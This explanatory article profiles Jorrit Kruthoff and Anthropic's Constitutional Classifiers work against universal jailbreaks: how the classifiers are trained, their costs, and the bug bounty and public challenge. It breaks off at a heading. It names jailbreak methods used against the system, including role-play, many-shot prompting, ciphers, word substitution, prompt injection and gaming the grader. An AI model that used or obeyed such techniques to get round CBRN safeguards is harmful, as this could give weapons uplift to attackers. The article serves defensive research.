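# Jorrit Kruthoff and Constitutional Classifiers: defending language models against universal jailbreaks

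## Jorrit Kruthoff and the problem of universal jailbreaks

Jorrit Kruthoff, a former theoretical physicist, is one of seven equal-contribution authors on *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. The paper describes a way to stop people from tricking a chatbot into helping them make weapons that could cause mass deaths. It adds separate models, called classifiers, which score text as harmful or harmless and can block a user's prompt or stop a reply partway through. Attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version without finding a single technique that drew detailed answers to most of the test questions. Anthropic later developed a successor that uses less computation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

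Kruthoff received a PhD from the University of Amsterdam in 2019 and was a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford University from 2019 to 2022, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's page *Jorrit Kruthoff*. Kruthoff then became a member of the Institute's School of Natural Sciences in Princeton, researching quantum gravity, the attempt to describe gravity with quantum theory. This research used simplified models with few dimensions to study the interiors and microscopic states of black holes. SciPost's *Contributor info* page lists nine physics papers with Kruthoff as an author between 2018 and 2022. Kruthoff continued to publish in physics after starting work on neural networks. Kruthoff's first paper on language models dates from January 2024, and Kruthoff and Levine's *Semi-classical dilaton gravity and the very blunt defect expansion* (2024) appeared a month later. Kruthoff was a co-author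 of the Anthropic paper the following year.

### How a small network carries the one

*Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* (Kruthoff, January 2024) uses integer addition as a test case for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes and which of its parts do the computing. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, consists of stacked layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position separately.

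Kruthoff split the schoolbook method of addition into four steps and looked for each of them inside networks of two layers. The sum 358 + 267 = 625 needs all four:

| Step | Hundreds | Tens | Units | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the digits | 3 + 2 = 5 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 8 + 7 = 15 | First layer |
| Is the sum 10 or more? | No | Yes | Yes | First layer |
| Does a carried one arrive from the right? | Yes | Yes | No | Second layer, attention |
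| Add the one and write the last digit | 6 | 2 | 5 | Second layer, MLP |

The networks worked on all columns in parallel, whereas a person goes from right to left. This makes a column that adds up to nine awkward, because it produces a carry only if it receives one from the column to its right. In 358 + 247, the tens digits add up to 9, and the one carried from the units makes 10. Kruthoff found that the first layer separated sums of nine from smaller sums.

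The evidence for this division of labour came largely from ablation, which means switching off one part of a network and checking which answers go wrong. Kruthoff trained six two-layer networks from different random starting points, and all of them learned three-digit addition perfectly. With the final MLP off, they still got at least 90 per cent of the digits right in sums without carrying. Where a digit needed a carried one, accuracy fell to 14 per cent or lower, and the wrong digits were missing only the carried one. With one attention head (a unit of the attention mechanism) in the second layer off instead, the networks still added a one wherever it belonged, but in sums without carrying they also added a stray one to about half of the hundreds digits and two thirds of the tens digits. So the head helps to determine where a one should go, and the MLP adds it.

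Kruthoff acknowledged in a footnote that "algorithm" overstates what these networks learned. Networks trained only on three-digit sums got 10 to 15 per cent of six-digit sums right. Adding just 100 six-digit sums to the training data brought their accuracy close to perfect.

The evidence for larger models was much weaker. Kruthoff gave 1,000 four-digit sums to each of three language models with about seven billion parameters, Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr, which answered 33, 87 and 85 per cent correctly. Between 164 attention heads (in Alpaca) and 239 (in Zephyr) lined up matching digits at least partly in the way the small networks had. Only a few of these heads stood out as important for addition. Switching off a single pair cut Alpaca's accuracy to 17 per cent and Llemma's to 30, and switching off either of two pairs cut Zephyr's to about 35. Llemma's internal states also separated sums by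 whether they required carrying a one. But these findings are compatible with several ways of adding. Kruthoff called the evidence "suggestive" and did not claim to have traced the whole procedure in any of the three models.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models have separate circuits for separate digit positions, and that these also operate in sums with carries, which fits Kruthoff's picture fairly well. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes instead that the models represent numbers in a form that lets them add by trigonometry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites several studies that found only rules of thumb in large pretrained models, and behaviour inconsistent with carrying from right to left. It adds that their training data never forced these models to carry systematically.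 Kruthoff's small networks had little else to learn, so the account of them can be right even if large models add differently.

### Kruthoff's part in the 2025 paper

*Constitutional Classifiers* has more than forty authors. Its statement of contributions lists Kruthoff among the six people who "led classifier training", with Jerry Wei, Jesse Mu, Alwin Peng, Hoagy Cunningham and Eric Christiansen, and among the five who "led classifier experimentation and analysis", with Wei, Peng, Meg Tong and Mrinank Sharma. It credits other people with generating the synthetic training data, building the automated attacks and evaluations, running the public bounty programme and writing the text. The statement does not specify what each person did within the two classifier groups, and the paper's arguments belong to its authors jointly.

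There is no known talk, blog post or interview by Kruthoff on AI safety, and no known later paper on AI. Four co-authors, Sharma, Wei, Tong and Ethan Perez, discussed the work on video in getAbstract's *Defending Against AI Jailbreaks* (2025), but Kruthoff was not among the speakers. Kruthoff is also missing from the list of Safeguards Research Team members that Anthropic published in 2025, and did not co-author the 2026 successor paper. These last two absences don't show where Kruthoff works, because the team list also omits Cunningham, who became the successor's first author, and only two of the seven equal contributors to the 2025 paper, Sharma and Wei, co-authored the successor.

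### What makes a jailbreak universal

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to prevent. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Claude's training covers questions about producing biological and chemical weapons, but models with such training are still vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). One well-known attack, "Do Anything Now", tells the model to play a character without rules. Another, many-shot jailbreaking, fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, so that the model continues the pattern.

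In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues collected successful attacks and trained the chatbot to refuse them. The refusals did not carry over reliably from one setting to another, for instance from ordinary text to computer code, so the researchers turned to classifiers separate from the chatbot.

*Constitutional Classifiers* addresses universal jailbreaks rather than all jailbreaks. It defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a particular domain and draws out highly detailed and specific harmful information. A prompt that extracts a single dangerous fact once falls outside this definition. The main experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A team from the research organisation FAR.AI attacked the classifiers in cooperation with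 Anthropic. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes a universal jailbreak as "like a recipe" for getting accurate harmful information again and again, and distinguishes it from the problem of a chatbot that once produced something toxic.

Sharma and colleagues judged how detailed an answer was by comparing it with those from a helpful-only model, which developers have trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The helpful-only model's answers show roughly what the chatbot would output with no safeguards. A universal jailbreak in effect removes the chatbot's safeguards.

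### Why these attacks and not others

The case for focusing on universal jailbreaks assumes an attacker without expert training who wants to do what normally takes an expert. Safety researchers call the help such a person gets from a model "uplift". Sharma and colleagues argue that significant uplift depends on three conditions, each of which corresponds to a phrase in their definition.

The answers must be reliable, because a novice cannot tell a correct protocol from a plausible wrong one. They must cover most of the novice's questions, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice may get stuck at any of them. They must also be specific, because general, encyclopaedia-level knowledge does not explain how to carry out a laboratory procedure.

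Some simple arithmetic shows why the second condition matters so much. Sharma and colleagues use a simplified model in which a scientific process has *N* consecutive steps, all of which must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole process succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. An attacker who gets a usable answer nine times in ten would complete a 20-step process about 12 per cent of the time. If only half the answers are usable, the chance falls to about one in a million. On this reasoning, a defence that only makes jailbreaks unreliable could remove most of the danger, even though some harmful text still gets through.

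Sharma and colleagues call their model illustrative, partly because real steps differ in difficulty. An attacker can also retry a failed question, combine several jailbreaks or look up the easy parts elsewhere, and each of these raises the odds of success well above the simple product. The type of attacker matters even more, since a trained chemist who lacks one step needs only one good answer, which a narrow jailbreak may supply. Sharma and colleagues therefore limit their claim to non-experts, and say that preventing universal jailbreaks would greatly reduce real-world CBRN risk once models are capable enough for that risk to be substantial.

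The distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks was publicly disputed in June 2026, this time over cybersecurity. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order appeared to rest on a reported jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that this technique was narrow, that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, and that recalling models over narrow ones would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. It also conceded that perfect resistance is probably not possible at present and that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. The government gave no specifics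 in its letter, so this description of the technique comes from the company whose product was at stake.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), and access returned the next day. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks.

### Three requirements for a defence

Robustness to universal jailbreaks is the first of three requirements that Sharma and colleagues set for their system. This requirement is trivial to meet on its own, because a classifier that blocks everything is perfectly robust.

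The second requirement is therefore that the defence be practical to deploy. The extra computation must stay affordable. Replies must still begin promptly and appear on the screen as the chatbot writes them, which rules out any check that has to wait for the finished answer. The classifiers must also produce few false positives, which are harmless requests or replies that they block. A chemistry student asking about reaction rates uses much of the same vocabulary as someone asking about nerve agents, so a classifier that reacts to vocabulary would often block the student. A stricter threshold for blocking makes the defence more robust because it catches more attacks, but it also produces more false positives.

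The third requirement is flexibility. Attackers invent new techniques, and the harms that worry a developer change as models improve, so the developer must be able to update the defence without starting again. Sharma and colleagues judge several alternatives partly by their flexibility. They consider removing dangerous material from the training data inflexible because the developer must choose what to exclude before training begins. "Unlearning", which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model, often leaves some of it behind. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can make it more resistant, but users wait longer and the developer pays for the extra computation. A developer can retrain a separate classifier when a new attack or kind of harm appears, without retraining the chatbot.

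## How the classifiers are trained and how they decide

### From written rules to training data

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and collecting enough by hand would take a long time whenever a new danger appeared. Sharma and colleagues therefore had language models generate most of the examples from a constitution, here meaning a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. (Anthropic also uses the name for a separate document about Claude's character.) In an example from Anthropic's announcement, the list permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas.

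The researchers' published constitution covers chemical weapons. Its list of harmful topics includes acquiring, producing, formulating or weaponising any Schedule 1 chemical, the most tightly controlled class under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It also includes getting round export controls and suppliers' checks.

The harmless list is much longer. It covers ordinary chemistry, such as baking, fireworks and school laboratory work, and everyday tasks such as making a sandwich. It even includes crimes such as counterfeiting money and writing ransomware, because these classifiers guard only against chemical weapons. Some entries echo the wording of the harmful list in an innocent setting, for example "Purification of natural gas" and "Accessing a college laboratory". Presumably these entries keep the classifier from learning to treat words like "purification" as dangerous in themselves.

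A helpful-only model then writes prompts for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies to each prompt. Even this model sometimes refuses or drifts off topic, so another model filters out the refusals. If refusals stayed in the data labeled "harmful", the classifier would learn to block them.

Next, the researchers vary the examples without changing their meaning. They translate and paraphrase them, change the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) and rewrite prompts in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. One forbidden question can therefore appear in many forms, all with the same label.

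They also automated the search for attacks. A helpful-only model received descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques, outlined a whole conversation and then filled it in stage by stage. Many of the resulting attacks got past the target model without getting an answer to the original question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. The researchers then kept only attacks that produced answers overlapping enough with those of a helpful-only model. They balanced these with about as many harmless questions on dangerous topics, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The two sets together generally made up less than 2 per cent of the training examples.

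This material improved the prototype that human attackers tested. The researchers left it out of the later chemical-weapons version because, in preliminary experiments, its "benign" examples were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy. Both versions were also trained on a pool of ordinary harmless text, which Anthropic drew from outside contractors' data rather than its users' conversations.

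### Why a list of harmless topics helps to catch attacks

A classifier that identifies harmless text more accurately gives that text lower scores. The developer can then lower the threshold to catch more attacks without blocking more harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues tested this by training classifiers without the synthetic data from the harmless list, while keeping the fixed pool of benign text. Including the harmless-list data improved robustness by more than 40 per cent. Dropping just one of ordinary chemistry, unrelated crimes or everyday tasks also hurt performance, especially for the output classifier. In preliminary work, the researchers reduced false positives further by adding topics that an earlier version had wrongly blocked and then retraining.

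*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report by the start-up Astroware AI on a classifier with open weights, takes the idea further. Its constitution has 2,940 subcategories, and each harmful one is paired with a harmless one that has the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. For example, a prompt about how a type of malware works might come once from an attacker and once from someone defending a network.

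### Checking the prompt

The input classifier is a language model that the researchers fine-tuned, or trained further, to finish a sentence. A template surrounds the user's prompt with instructions and ends with the words "The dialog was". The model continues with "harmful" or "not harmful", so the next-word probabilities provide a score.

The input classifier also blocks any attempt to teach the chatbot a cipher or private code, whatever the message says, because the output classifier sees only the reply and may not be able to decode it. The template also treats completely unintelligible text as harmful. As a result, the system can block someone who invents a secret code for fun.

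Both classifiers worked best when training started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Sharma and colleagues suggest that safety training interferes because it teaches a different idea of harm. A safety-trained model may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, but this constitution covers only chemical weapons.

### Stopping a reply partway through

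The output classifier has to work while the chatbot is still writing. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the *complete* reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply as soon as this estimate exceeds the threshold.

The estimate comes from a value head, a small added component that converts a weighted sum of the classifier's internal activations into a probability. The researchers found that completing a sentence worked better than a value head for both classifiers, though the difference was smaller for the output classifier. They still chose the value head for the output classifier because it made streaming simpler to implement. The classifier can store its intermediate results and process only the newest token, instead of reprocessing the whole reply each time.

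During training, the classifier sees complete replies with a label *y*, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. For a reply of *T* tokens, the training procedure minimises this loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are:

*L* = λ · *L*<sub>next token</sub> + Σ<sub>*k* = 1 to *T*</sub> BCE(*y*, *p*<sub>*k*</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the predicted probability of harm after the first *k* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −ln *p*<sub>*k*</sub> for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − *p*<sub>*k*</sub>) for a harmless one, so it penalises a confident mistake far more than a hesitant one. The other term measures how well the model still predicts each next token of the same reply. It is a regulariser, which limits overfitting, and λ sets its strength.

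The two natural choices for *p*<sub>*k*</sub> are the token's own score and the running maximum, which is the highest score so far. Using the token's own score gives every position its own training signal and makes training stable. The running maximum better matches how the classifier is used, because the system can't undo a decision to stop. But it passes a training signal only through the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

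Sharma and colleagues therefore move gradually from the token's own score to the running maximum:

*p*<sub>*k*</sub> = (1 − ω) · own score + ω · running maximum

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1, which it reaches three quarters of the way through training. Suppose that a four-token reply gets the scores below and that the threshold is 0.6:

| Token | Own score | Running maximum | Mix with ω = 0.5 |
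|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.505 |

In use, the system would stop the reply at the third token, so the fall to 0.30 would not matter. In training, the classifier also processes the fourth token, where the mix is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.505.

Training on the running maximum instead of the token's own score changes what the classifier learns from that fourth token. If the reply is harmless, the loss there rises from 0.36 to 1.24, and a single false alarm keeps adding to the loss for the rest of the reply. If the reply is harmful, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.34, because an earlier token already scored high and this one doesn't have to.

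### What label should a harmless beginning have?

In training, every prefix of a harmful reply is labelled "harmful", even if the reply begins with several innocent sentences. In their 2026 paper on the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues describe two replies that share an opening and differ only afterwards. Training with standard cross-entropy at every token pushes the prediction for this harmless opening towards 0.5.

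Later developers have dealt with this in opposite ways. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) mark the point where harm begins and label everything before it safe. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) explicitly treats the task as forecasting and trains a guard to predict how harmful the likely continuations are. On a streaming benchmark, this guard stopped more unsafe replies in time than a comparable one trained on marked boundaries. Sharma and colleagues train towards the label of the full reply, which is closer to forecasting.

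*HaloGuard 2.0* also describes a problem with synthetic data. In its first training set, about 98 per cent of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the reply. When Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt, it classified only 13.9 per cent of the pairs correctly. They then added training data built around these failures. Anthropic's first-generation output classifier could not rely on the prompt in this way because it was given only the reply. But it also lacked context that might be needed to recognise a disguised harmful reply, so Anthropic later replaced it with an exchange classifier.

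A streaming classifier can also block a harmful reply too late. Sharma and colleagues tested for this on 10,000 outputs from jailbreak attempts, cutting each blocked reply at the token where its score first crossed the threshold. A language model compared the text that remained after the cut with a helpful-only model's answer and judged it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17 per cent of the attempts. By this automated measure, most blocks came early enough.

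### Testing the improved version

The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, far too much for a public product. For the improved version, the researchers expanded the harmless list, used more training data and transformations, and recalibrated the thresholds. They also built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than the prototype's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the improved classifiers to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), released in October 2024, against questions about chemical weapons.

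The test attacks aimed at ten such questions. The researchers built the attacks from combinable components, including published jailbreaks, techniques from internal red teaming, ciphers, translations and rewordings by a language model. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, since a garbled attack would have made the defence look better than it was. A held-out set of 5,681 attempts used components and transformations absent from the training data. Some were entirely new jailbreaks, and others specifically targeted systems with classifiers.

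To grade the answers, a language model turned any coded text into plain English, then counted how many key topics each answer covered from a rubric based on five helpful-only answers. A jailbreak succeeded if the answer covered at least two topics and at least a quarter as many as helpful-only answers typically did, and if a final check confirmed that it addressed the question. This threshold was easier for attackers to meet than the one in the human red-teaming programme, which required half.

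The researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within three limits on false positives. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the system could block at most 5 per cent of single-turn prompts and raise false positives on longer conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, the increase could be at most 5 points. They tuned the thresholds on the same jailbreak dataset they used for testing, apparently including the held-out attacks. This gives the system an advantage in the test, but probably a small one, because they adjusted only two thresholds.

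With the classifiers, 4.4 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86 per cent without them, according to Anthropic's announcement. Three alternatives used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier without fine-tuning. One had only instructions, another reasoned step by step before deciding, and the third received 32 worked examples. Although they used a larger model, all three let more attacks through and refused more harmless traffic than the fine-tuned classifiers. They also cost more.

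Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of the human attackers' prompts on the prototype system and found that both classifiers reduced the number that succeeded. About 14 per cent succeeded against the chatbot's safety training alone, 2 per cent with the input classifier added, and 0.5 per cent with both classifiers.

### What the protection cost

On 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was not statistically significant, but a sample of this size may be too small to distinguish a slight rise from chance. The figure applies only to the chemical-weapons rules. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader CBRN constitution, the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74 per cent.

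The classifiers would affect chemists more than most people. The researchers selected 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. Claude itself refused 3.6 per cent of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 per cent. The false-positive rate was 1.50 per cent on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05 per cent on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. The average rate over all users can therefore be low even if the classifiers often block people whose legitimate work is closest to the forbidden subject.

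The classifiers added an estimated 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the chatbot. The estimate is based on Anthropic's public prices, not on measurements of a running system. It assumes that the classifiers process each finished reply once, without streaming, and that developers store the fixed instructions for reuse. In the traffic used for the estimate, prompts averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies about 600, so the input classifier accounted for nearly all of the added cost.

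Across five model sizes, larger classifiers were more robust when trained on the same data. On chemistry questions, they also generally produced fewer false positives at equal robustness. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that the small model has trouble with advanced chemistry mostly because its understanding is limited. More training data and more kinds of transformation generally helped too.

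In the scaling experiments, the output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on the familiar ones. The researchers had held out ways of disguising prompts, so the replies to those prompts weren't necessarily unfamiliar. Sharma and colleagues also think these attacks may have damaged the chatbot's answers, making them look more suspicious. Good performance on the held-out set is therefore weaker evidence of generalisation for the output classifiers than for the input classifiers.

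### What a fixed set of attacks can show

A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing defences because every system faces the same test, and developers can repeat it after each change. The fall in the attack success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent is good evidence that the classifiers stop a wide range of attacks that the chatbot alone doesn't.

The 4.4 per cent average is much weaker evidence about an attacker who learns from failures, because it comes from attacks written in advance. A real attacker would abandon the attacks that fail and refine those that come close. Even blind repetition would help. If each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and one harmful answer falls far short of a universal jailbreak, but a low average is a poor guide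 to how much effort a determined person would need.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 other defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model processes). The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that rely on prompting, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, while an automated search that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.

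New prompts can expose weaknesses even without an adaptive attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared open guard models on 1,300 public benchmark prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but it was 57.2 percentage points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped only 6.5 points. The held-out attacks in Anthropic's test offer some protection against this kind of overfitting, but the same team designed both the attacks and the defence, and outsiders may think of other attacks.

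Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, who draw on experience running the classifiers, similarly warn that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to a limited set of test cases. They recommend regular red teaming by people as well. In the automated test, no single transformation obtained answers to all ten questions. But when Anthropic invited the public in February 2025 to attack a system that also guarded against chemical weapons, one team found a universal jailbreak within a week.

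## What human attackers achieved

### A bounty for breaking the prototype

Before the public challenge, Anthropic ran a two-month bug bounty, paying invited outsiders to find flaws in the prototype. It had announced the programme in summer 2024 in *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, and ran it through HackerOne, a company that organises bug bounties. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 of them, including university professors, experienced red teamers and motivated newcomers. Sharma and colleagues count 183 as active, meaning that each sent at least 15 queries and was blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

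The attackers had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered, and $95,000 in total. The attackers knew how the defence was built. For most of the programme they could also resubmit a report once, after learning which of their answers had passed.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the attackers' working time from usage logs. They divided the logs into equal periods and counted the whole of any period with at least one query as working time. They chose the period length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's abstract gives a more cautious figure of over 3,000 hours. The survey participants may have overstated their hours, so the estimate could still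 be too high.

### Scoring an answer

The programme graded answers with rubrics, as the automated tests later did. A language model counted how many of the rubric's key topics each answer covered. To make the rubric for a question, a language model listed the technical points in several answers from a helpful-only model, grouped them by topic and merged the lists.

A typical helpful-only answer covers only about two thirds of the merged rubric, so the researchers compared attackers' answers with the average helpful-only score. An answer that scored at least half that average reached "half detail", which was enough for payment. A stricter threshold required about as much detail as a helpful-only answer. The rubric for one published question has 12 topics, and covering five was enough for half detail.

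The attackers submitted 113 reports. Sharma and colleagues excluded 28, mostly because they were invalid or off topic, and analysed the other 85. At half detail, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, but none answered all ten. At full detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful person answered six across all their reports. The questions differed greatly in difficulty. Over 30 reports answered the easiest one at half detail, but only four answered the hardest.

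The test used a stricter standard for a universal jailbreak than the paper's own definition, which requires answers to "the vast majority" of questions. Under that definition, a report that answered eight or nine out of ten might qualify if half the detail were enough. The full-detail results are less ambiguous, since five out of ten is not a vast majority.

One report at first seemed to answer all ten questions. The researchers traced this to an error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. They did not count the report because the classifier had recognised the harm. That is reasonable in a test of classifiers, but an attacker benefits from leaked text whatever the cause. Sharma and colleagues conclude that developers must test the whole deployed system as well as the classifiers.

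### Attacking the grader

The attackers tried many techniques, including role-play, encodings, text hidden in images, and long conversations that moved gradually towards the forbidden subject. The successful reports included no well-known universal jailbreaks, such as many-shot jailbreaking. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly relied on two simpler methods. Some attackers reworded harmful questions into harmless ones about related processes. Others asked for very long answers, which were likely to mention many of the rubric's topics by chance.

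Both methods could earn points without producing usable instructions. A general description of laboratory work shares many terms with a dangerous protocol, but lacks the details that make the protocol work. Unlike the automated tests, the bounty had no final check that an answer addressed the original question, so its scores probably overstate what the attackers obtained.

This reading depends on the researchers' own inspection of the answers, and they published examples for only one question. Attackers also earned their money once an answer had half the detail, so they had little reason to look for a better one. The results therefore don't show how far the same people could have gone with a larger reward for complete answers.

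### Three versions of the defence

The prototype, which refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, was hard to break partly because it blocked so much. The low refusal rates in the same paper come from later classifiers, which the bounty's participants never attacked:

| Classifiers | Subject | Effect on ordinary traffic | Attacks in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | About 44% refused | Two months of human red teaming |
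| Improved method | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% false positives | Replay of prompts from the bounty |
| Improved method | Chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | Automated attacks |

The replay used a random tenth of the bounty prompts, and Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it reached half detail. Even the helpful-only model succeeded only about 16 per cent of the time. The researchers think this is because attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so a full reply no longer answered the original. Claude's safety training lowered the rate slightly, to 14 per cent, while the two classifiers together cut it to 0.5 per cent.

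The classifiers therefore stopped nearly all of the prompts that worked on Claude without them. But a random sample is mostly failed experiments and early drafts, and a serious attacker would use only the best prompts.

The improved CBRN classifiers did even better on the same sample, although they blocked far less ordinary traffic. This suggests that most of the prototype's refusals were unnecessary. The result is weaker evidence of robustness than the bounty itself, because the attackers had shaped their prompts around the prototype's weaknesses and nobody had yet looked for weaknesses in the new version. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues caution that the comparison may not be representative.

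### From ten questions to a weapon

Sharma and colleagues used the bounty results to estimate how much the classifiers would hinder a real project. They returned to their simplified model, in which a project has *N* steps that must all succeed. Based on their most successful attacker, they assumed a 60 per cent chance of a fully detailed answer at each step and a 40 per cent chance of a half-detailed one.

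The chance of getting ten fully detailed answers in a row is then 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6 per cent. But a half-detailed answer may be enough for some steps. The model assumes that a step succeeds 95 per cent of the time with full detail and 50 per cent of the time with half, which gives an overall chance per step of

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

Without classifiers every answer is fully detailed, and the chance per step is 0.95. The small difference grows quickly with the number of steps:

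| Steps | Success without classifiers | Success with classifiers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 7% | 8 times |
| 20 | 36% | 0.5% | 67 times |
| 50 | 8% | 0.0002% | About 36,000 times |

Sharma and colleagues report a roughly 100,000-fold median reduction for 50 steps. The average in the table shows a smaller reduction because a few attackers got lucky.

These reductions depend heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. If 60 per cent of attackers instead find a technique that gives full detail at every step, while the others get half detail throughout, the average chance of success per step is still 77 per cent. But about 36 per cent of attackers complete a ten-step project, and the classifiers reduce success by a factor of only 1.7, however many steps there are. A technique that works at every step is a universal jailbreak, so the model's large reductions hold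 only if attackers don't have one. The bounty results support that condition for the prototype, since the best reports succeeded on only some questions.

Retries matter almost as much. If an attacker could recognise every failed step and repeat it once with the same chance of success, the chance of completing ten steps behind the classifiers would rise from 7 to 58 per cent. A novice often can't tell which step went wrong, and for some steps a failure may be costly or dangerous. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers could recover from some errors, and that their per-step success rates are rough guesses. They also think the 60 per cent figure favours attackers, because it comes from the best of more than a hundred people, who received feedback and could exploit a flawed grader.

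### The public challenge of February 2025

In Anthropic's next test, from 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The questions formed a series of levels, and an automated grader checked whether each answer was detailed enough to pass.

According to Anthropic's updated announcement, 13,960 people tried the demo, in more than 800,000 chats and an estimated 10,000 hours or more. They include 339 participants who passed at least one level and who together spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

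VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* describes an interface bug that let some users in the first days advance through the levels without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic offered no prize at the start, but on 5 February it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. On 9 February Jan Leike, a co-author of the paper, announced that someone had passed them all, though without a universal jailbreak, as The Decoder (2025) reported. By the end, four entrants had passed every level. Anthropic accepted the jailbreak by the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova as universal. It judged Hunter Senft-Grupp's jailbreak a borderline case, because it needed parts of the answer to the last question as input and substantial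 changes for some of the other questions. Valen Tagliabue, the first to finish, and Andres Aldana used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The four entrants received $55,000 in total.

The most successful techniques included ciphers, role-play, replacing suspicious words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. Sharma and colleagues had trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, so if the demo used the same training, some of those attempts got past the classifier.

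The grader also made mistakes, such as refusing to grade about 1 per cent of all submissions and 10 per cent of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26 per cent of all results, and it regraded the submissions of two people who had been stuck on the last level. The errors probably made little difference to the outcome.

The demo showed that a determined team could find a universal jailbreak against at least one version of the system within a week. It is unclear whether the practical classifiers failed where the strict prototype had held, because neither Anthropic nor HackerOne identifies the version used in the demo. The focus on chemical weapons and the date both suggest the improved version, which the paper had introduced that same week. However, Anthropic published no refusal rate for the demo and may have set its thresholds differently.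 The demo also had fewer questions than the bounty and gave quicker feedback.

### Was the challenge easier than real misuse?

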